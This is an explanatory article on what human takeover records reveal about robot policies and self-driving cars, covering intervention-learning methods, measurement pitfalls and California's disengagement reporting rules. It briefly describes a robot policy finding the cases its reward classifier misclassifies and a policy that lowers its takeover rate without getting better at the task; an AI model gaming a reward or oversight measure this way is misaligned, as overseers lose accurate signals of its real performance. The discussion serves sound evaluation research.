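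A policy trained with RLIF can exceed the operator's manual skill, but little in its training pushes it to exceed the operator's standards. If the operator is content to let the arm spend eight seconds on a flap, a faster movement gets no extra reward. RECAP and ROVE penalise every step, so they reward finishing faster. Their policies improve mainly by favouring the better actions already in the recordings, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores only through random variation in its movements and through human intervention. RECAP also labels every correction as positive, which pulls the policy back towards the operator's habits wherever people often intervene.

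An independent measure can also be wrong. HIL-SERL's classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate on test images, but a policy that trains against one for hours may find the cases it misclassifies. If a loop trapped under the lid is hidden from the camera, a badly packed box earns the same reward as a good one. An operator who notices the loop can correct it, but HIL-SERL does not penalise the policy for the takeover. RLIF would, so combining the two signals might catch faults that either one misses.

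## What intervention records show about policies and people

Companies and researchers also use takeover records to judge how good a policy is. If the operator of the packing arm took over ten times an hour in March and twice an hour in June, the policy has probably improved, but the operator may also have become more patient, or the June boxes may have been easier to close.

### Four measures that can disagree

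The takeover rate is the number of takeovers per hour, mile or task. The human share is the proportion of time steps under human control. Unassisted success is the share of attempts the policy completes when no one is allowed to help, and joint success is the share that the robot and the person complete together.

Suppose two policies each make 100 one-minute attempts to pack a box. Policy A snags a loop of chain on the rim in 30 attempts, and the operator always frees it in four seconds. Policy B drops the chain on the floor in only ten attempts, but each repair takes the operator 30 seconds, and half the repairs fail. Without help, all 40 of these attempts would have failed.

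| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per hour | 18 | 6 | B |
| Human share of the time | 2% | 5% | A |
| Unassisted success | 70% | 90% | B |
| Joint success | 100% | 95% | A |

A factory with an operator always at hand might prefer A, while one that wants to leave the arm alone overnight would prefer B.

### Zero takeovers and failed attempts

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, tracked the human share while training a 16-joint robot hand. The operator takes over with a foot pedal, and the software logs the pedal's state at every step. If attempt i lasts Tᵢ steps and the operator controls uᵢ of them, the rolling intervention fraction after attempt k is

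ρₖ = (uₖ₋₄ + … + uₖ) / (Tₖ₋₄ + … + Tₖ)

Suppose four attempts last 100 steps each without help, and a fifth lasts 600 steps, 300 of them under human control. The fraction of steps under human control is 300 / 1,000, or 30%. Averaging the five attempts' shares would give 10%, because every attempt would count equally, regardless of length.

The WHIRL method trains a network to predict whether the operator will have control at the next step, then trains the policy to avoid actions that make a takeover likely. It keeps the prediction out of the value function so that the operator's habits do not distort estimates of future reward. On a drawer-opening task, the final intervention fraction was 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for a similar system without the predictive model.

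A policy trained to avoid takeovers might achieve a low takeover fraction without getting better at the task, so the unassisted tests matter more. WHIRL opened the drawer in 19 of 20 unassisted attempts and the other system in 15. On three tasks that involved picking up objects, WHIRL succeeded in 90% to 100% of 30 attempts and the other system in 60% to 83%. The paper reports significant gains on all three, but two are significant only in a one-sided test. Each method had one training run per task, with one operator.

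Both systems eventually reached an intervention fraction of zero on these three tasks, yet the one without the predictive model later failed 17% to 40% of its unassisted attempts. The takeover rule may explain part of this gap. The operator stepped in only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave the workspace, but the final test also counted running out of time as a failure. A hand that fumbled until time ran out would therefore have failed the test without ever triggering a takeover.

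Five attempts are also too few to reveal an occasional failure. A policy that fails 17% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and even one that fails 40% of the time has an 8% chance.

### What else affects the takeover rate

A more cautious operator can raise the takeover rate even when the policy stays the same. Suppose the packing arm makes 20 risky passes over the rim in an hour, and four would end in failure without help. A nervous operator who takes over in 15 of them has three times the takeover rate of a patient operator who takes over in five. Most of the nervous operator's takeovers are unnecessary, but no one can tell from the log which ones.

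The difficulty of the work can even reverse a ranking. In this invented example, each car drives 10,000 miles:

| Road | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 9 takeovers in 9,000 miles | 1 takeover in 2,000 miles |
| City | 20 takeovers in 1,000 miles | 80 takeovers in 8,000 miles |
| All roads | 29 takeovers | 81 takeovers |

Car 2 goes twice as far between takeovers as Car 1 on both kinds of road, but it has the worse total because it does most of its driving in the city.

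### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report each year their disengagements, or occasions when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), covers more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The table gives the figures for three companies from *New CA DMV Numbers*, published by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes a plan to limit Uber's liability for driverless cars.

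| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance cannot explain the difference between Zoox's and Waymo's disengagement rates. If disengagements occur independently, Zoox's 20 are consistent with a true rate between one per 39,000 miles and one per 99,000 miles. Waymo's 174 are consistent with a rate between one per 17,000 miles and one per 22,000 miles.

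But the table does not show that Zoox's software is three times as good. The companies drive different routes, and the DMV warns that the reports are not designed to compare companies. The reports also leave out driving under deployment permits, which cover commercial service. If a company tests mainly new vehicles and unfamiliar roads while its proven cars carry passengers, its reported rate will make its software look worse than it is.

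Comparisons over time have similar problems. Waymo drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to The Robot Report, and its 2025 figure is more than a third lower. Over the same period, Waymo took the drivers out of many of its cars and built a service that makes over a million passenger trips a month in California. The drop seems more likely to come from a change in what the company was testing than from a decline in its software.

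Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ranked second in 2020 with 28,520 miles between disengagements. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Miles between disengagements are a poor measure of how a car behaves after a collision or how honestly a company reports one.

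Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things. In its report for 2016, Waymo distinguished failures and safety problems from other reasons for taking over, such as making the ride more comfortable or smoothing traffic.

Even the state's own documents describe the old rule in conflicting ways. The definition quoted by the California State Assembly covers technology failures and cases where safety requires a takeover. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the replacement rules, says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

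### What California counts now

California ended disengagement reporting on 28 April 2026. In the DMV's view, the reports did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies now report miles driven, crashes and three other kinds of event:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies that sell Level 3 cars must report such takeovers too.
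- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking during tests.** A car on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed.

Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting starts on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports are due on 30 September. The rules may not last, because the California Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

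The new categories cover commercial service, which the old reports did not, and exclude takeovers for comfort. If a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company still has to decide whether the system had failed or the driver was being cautious. Needless takeovers no longer count against the policy, but a company can also exclude a justified takeover by classifying it as needless.

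San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), raised related objections to a late draft, warning that companies could exploit the word "active" in "active travel lane" and that a car waiting 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote help might not count as immobilised. The final definition, as quoted by the California State Assembly, still contains "active" and does not cover a car that moves on after an assistant suggests a path. A company that frees its stuck cars with advice would therefore report fewer immobilisations than one that drives them out remotely, even if the cars got stuck equally often.

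SFMTA supported reporting hard braking as an early sign of crash risk, but pointed out that it can reflect either excellent driving or a failure to anticipate danger. The agency also noted that almost no roads in San Francisco would meet the 35 mph threshold, although more automated driving had happened there than anywhere else in the state. It had asked for mileage by county and large city, which would have helped with the problem of the two cars above, but the draft did not include it.

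### The counts that companies keep secret

Neither the old rules nor the new ones reveal how often robotaxis request advice from remote assistants, and all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned withheld the number. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who called for regulation after the San Francisco power cut, told Wired that companies have an incentive to hide the figures because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

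Tesla told the senator that the information would reveal trade secrets it needs to stay competitive. Waymo and May Mobility called it "confidential business information", according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*. A rival could learn from the counts, for example, how many staff a service needs and therefore roughly what it costs to run.

Cummings's argument is somewhat persuasive, because a company with a very low count could use it to reassure passengers and regulators. But if embarrassment were the only reason for withholding counts, the company with the lowest count would have a reason to publish, unless it did not know that its count was the lowest. Companies may also fear that people will misread the counts. Waymo's cars used to request confirmation at some dark traffic lights as a precaution, and a car that never requested it would have had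 a lower count without being safer.

Secrecy about how often cars request help is weak evidence that the systems are poor, but it prevents outsiders from checking Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen. Companies could report the figures confidentially to a regulator, using one definition of a request. This would largely meet the objection that the figures are trade secrets, although the public would still not learn how much help the cars need.

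### What 100 hours without a takeover can prove

As policies improve, takeovers become rare and the rate becomes harder to measure. Suppose the packing arm runs for 100 hours without a takeover. If takeovers occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of a clean record is e^(−100λ). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance satisfies

e^(−100λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 100 = 0.03

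If a robot runs for 100 hours without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as one every 33 hours, at 95% confidence. One takeover in those 100 hours would raise that upper limit to one every 21 hours, and three would raise it to one every 13 hours.

A robot arm has to run for about 3,000 hours without a takeover to show that takeovers happen no more than once every 1,000 hours. The same arithmetic applies to crashes. If human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that they do at least as well. This fits RAND's estimate of hundreds of millions and sometimes billions of miles, quoted by Consumer Watchdog. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

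These calculations assume that neither the policy nor its surroundings change. If engineers update the policy every five hours, the latest version has at most five hours without a takeover, which alone are consistent with a rate as high as one takeover every 1.7 hours. Earlier hours are evidence about the new version only if the update has not introduced a new fault. Similarly, a hundred hours with one kind of box are little evidence of how the policy will handle the next kind.

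The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every failure. An operator who has had nothing to do for 99 hours is likely to be less attentive in the hundredth, so a record with no interventions may partly reflect missed failures.

### Where corrections fall

Takeover records are more useful for finding a policy's weaknesses than for ranking it. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) examined corrections on three precise tasks: stacking trays, putting a marker in a narrow groove and stacking cups in a fixed holder. The tasks were done with the seven-joint right arm of Miroki, a humanoid robot. The policies had learned from about 55 demonstrations per task. They generally reached the right place, but then failed because of small errors during alignment or placement.

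An operator with a SpaceMouse added small adjustments to the policy's movements in eight to ten attempts per task. The researchers used these adjustments to train a module called Adaptive Residual Correction, or ARC, and left the original policy unchanged. ARC produces the action

executed action = policy's action + g × r

where r is a learned adjustment to the seven joints and g is a gate, equal to 1 when the adjustment is active and 0 otherwise.

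The gate is a classifier trained on the five time steps before each correction. The researchers excluded the steps during corrections because the operator's input had already changed the situation. In ten unassisted runs of the original policy, this gate opened in all ten, while a gate trained on the steps during corrections never opened.

It is much easier for the gate to open at some point in a run than to open at the right moment. On the marker task, it identified 17 of 36 correction onsets in recordings held out of its training, so it missed more than half of the operator's decisions to intervene. Averaged over different thresholds, roughly 14% of the moments it flagged came just before a correction, compared with 4% for random flags.

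The directions of the corrections were much more regular. A direction here means a fixed combination of joint movements, such as raising the shoulder slightly while bending the elbow and wrist to match. To find the main ones, the researchers averaged the products of the corrections' joint components,

M = (1/N) Σ rᵢrᵢᵀ

and took the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Three directions contained 97.3% of the corrections' squared size on the trays. Two directions contained 96.0% on the marker and 97.7% on the cups. If corrections had been equally large in all seven directions, two would have contained only 29% and three 43%. The directions also barely changed when the researchers left out any one recording.

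This regularity may come more from the tasks than from human skill. The arm is in nearly the same posture each time it reaches the groove, so a given sideways or downward nudge of the gripper takes nearly the same combination of joint movements. A SpaceMouse also makes it natural to push along one or two axes at a time.

ARC uses the human corrections to limit when and in which directions it explores, but does not copy them. In each practice attempt, the robot applies a small push along one of the main directions whenever the gate is open. Reinforcement learning then uses the task reward to find which adjustments lead to success. The table compares ARC after two rounds of practice with the original policy and with a network that uses the same gate but copies the operator's adjustments.

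| Task | Original policy | Copied corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Put the marker in the groove | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stack cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

ARC raised average success from 33.3% to 75.0%, while copying the corrections gave about 31%. ARC also made smaller adjustments. In the same situations, its median largest joint adjustment was 0.14 degrees, compared with 0.52 degrees for a copying network restricted to the same directions. Where the adjustments were large enough to compare, the two pushed the same way along the main direction only 38% of the time.

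ARC had one advantage in the comparison because, unlike the copying network, it practised on the robot. Singh and colleagues did not report success rates for an always-open gate or for randomly chosen directions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the human corrections. With 12 attempts per task, even the perfect score on the trays is compatible with a true success rate of about 78%.

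The errors clustered in the final contact partly because the researchers chose tasks that demand precision at the end. But other robot studies found similar patterns. Song, Fu and colleagues saw pretrained policies reach for the right object and fail at the moment of contact, and Mandlekar and colleagues found that people tended to take over just before a bottleneck.

Policies also struggle to recover from mistakes, because ordinary demonstrations rarely include recoveries. Unusual scenes are more prominent in the records of cars on public roads. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones.

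### Skill or a better view

These records may show that people have recovery skills that policies lack. An operator can usually free a snagged loop of chain even if they have never seen one in exactly that position. But the person may instead have had an advantage, such as a better view of the box, knowledge of what had happened a minute earlier, or a different plan for the task.

Training results help separate the two readings. ARC raised success from 33.3% to 75.0% with the same cameras and joint sensors, so most of those attempts did not need a better view. Many of the policies that improved after training on corrections likewise lacked something they could learn with their existing sensors. This was not necessarily the operator's skill, since ARC's adjustments often differed from the human ones.

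In other cases information does seem to matter, as when a loop of chain was hidden from the camera under the lid. Waymo responded to the San Francisco power cut by giving its cars more information about outages, which also suggests that the cars had lacked context.

Neither explanation fits the construction zones well. Waymo's cars have sensors on all sides, so a poor view is unlikely to be the main problem. Human drivers recognise roadworks even when the layout is unfamiliar because they understand what cones, barriers and workers mean. That understanding is closer to general knowledge than to manual skill, and a few corrections at one site may not teach it.

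Some apparent gaps also reflect different strategies. Teegavarapu and colleagues suspected that their operators and policies had often settled on different solutions. In those cases, a takeover shows only that the operator and the policy disagreed.

A more direct test would restart the robot many times from the moment of takeover. In some trials the policy would continue, in others a person who sees only the policy's camera images would take over, and in the rest a person with a full view would. If the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, the person with only camera images in 70%, and the person with a full view in 90%, the full view would account for 20 percentage points of the improvement and the person's skill and knowledge for the other 50. Adding a group of people who had not watched the earlier part of the attempt would show how much that history mattered.

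### When the policy does better than the person

A takeover log is biased towards showing people as better than robots, because it records when a person expected to do better than the robot but not when the robot did better than the person would have. In Jiang and colleagues' third tunnel, for instance, the robot covered more ground alone than with help. Policies trained with RLIF far outscored the weak simulated operators that supervised them, and HIL-SERL's policies were faster than policies trained to copy people.

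According to SAN's *No driver, no ticket?*, Waymo said in March 2026 that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers under the same conditions. The figure is the company's own. It covers cars that can call on remote assistants, so it measures how well the software and the assistants perform together rather than the software alone.

Public crash counts alone do not show how safe a self-driving system is. The Los Angeles Times reported in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. Of the 186 reported by early October 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was stopped, and more than 80% caused no apparent injuries. Experts told the newspaper that the current data reflect limited operating conditions.

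Waymo's claim and the freeway ban can both be justified. A car that never gets tired or drunk may injure fewer people per mile overall than human drivers do and still be more dangerous in construction zones. Construction zones make up a small part of all driving, so the overall injury rate could remain low even if the cars handled them badly.
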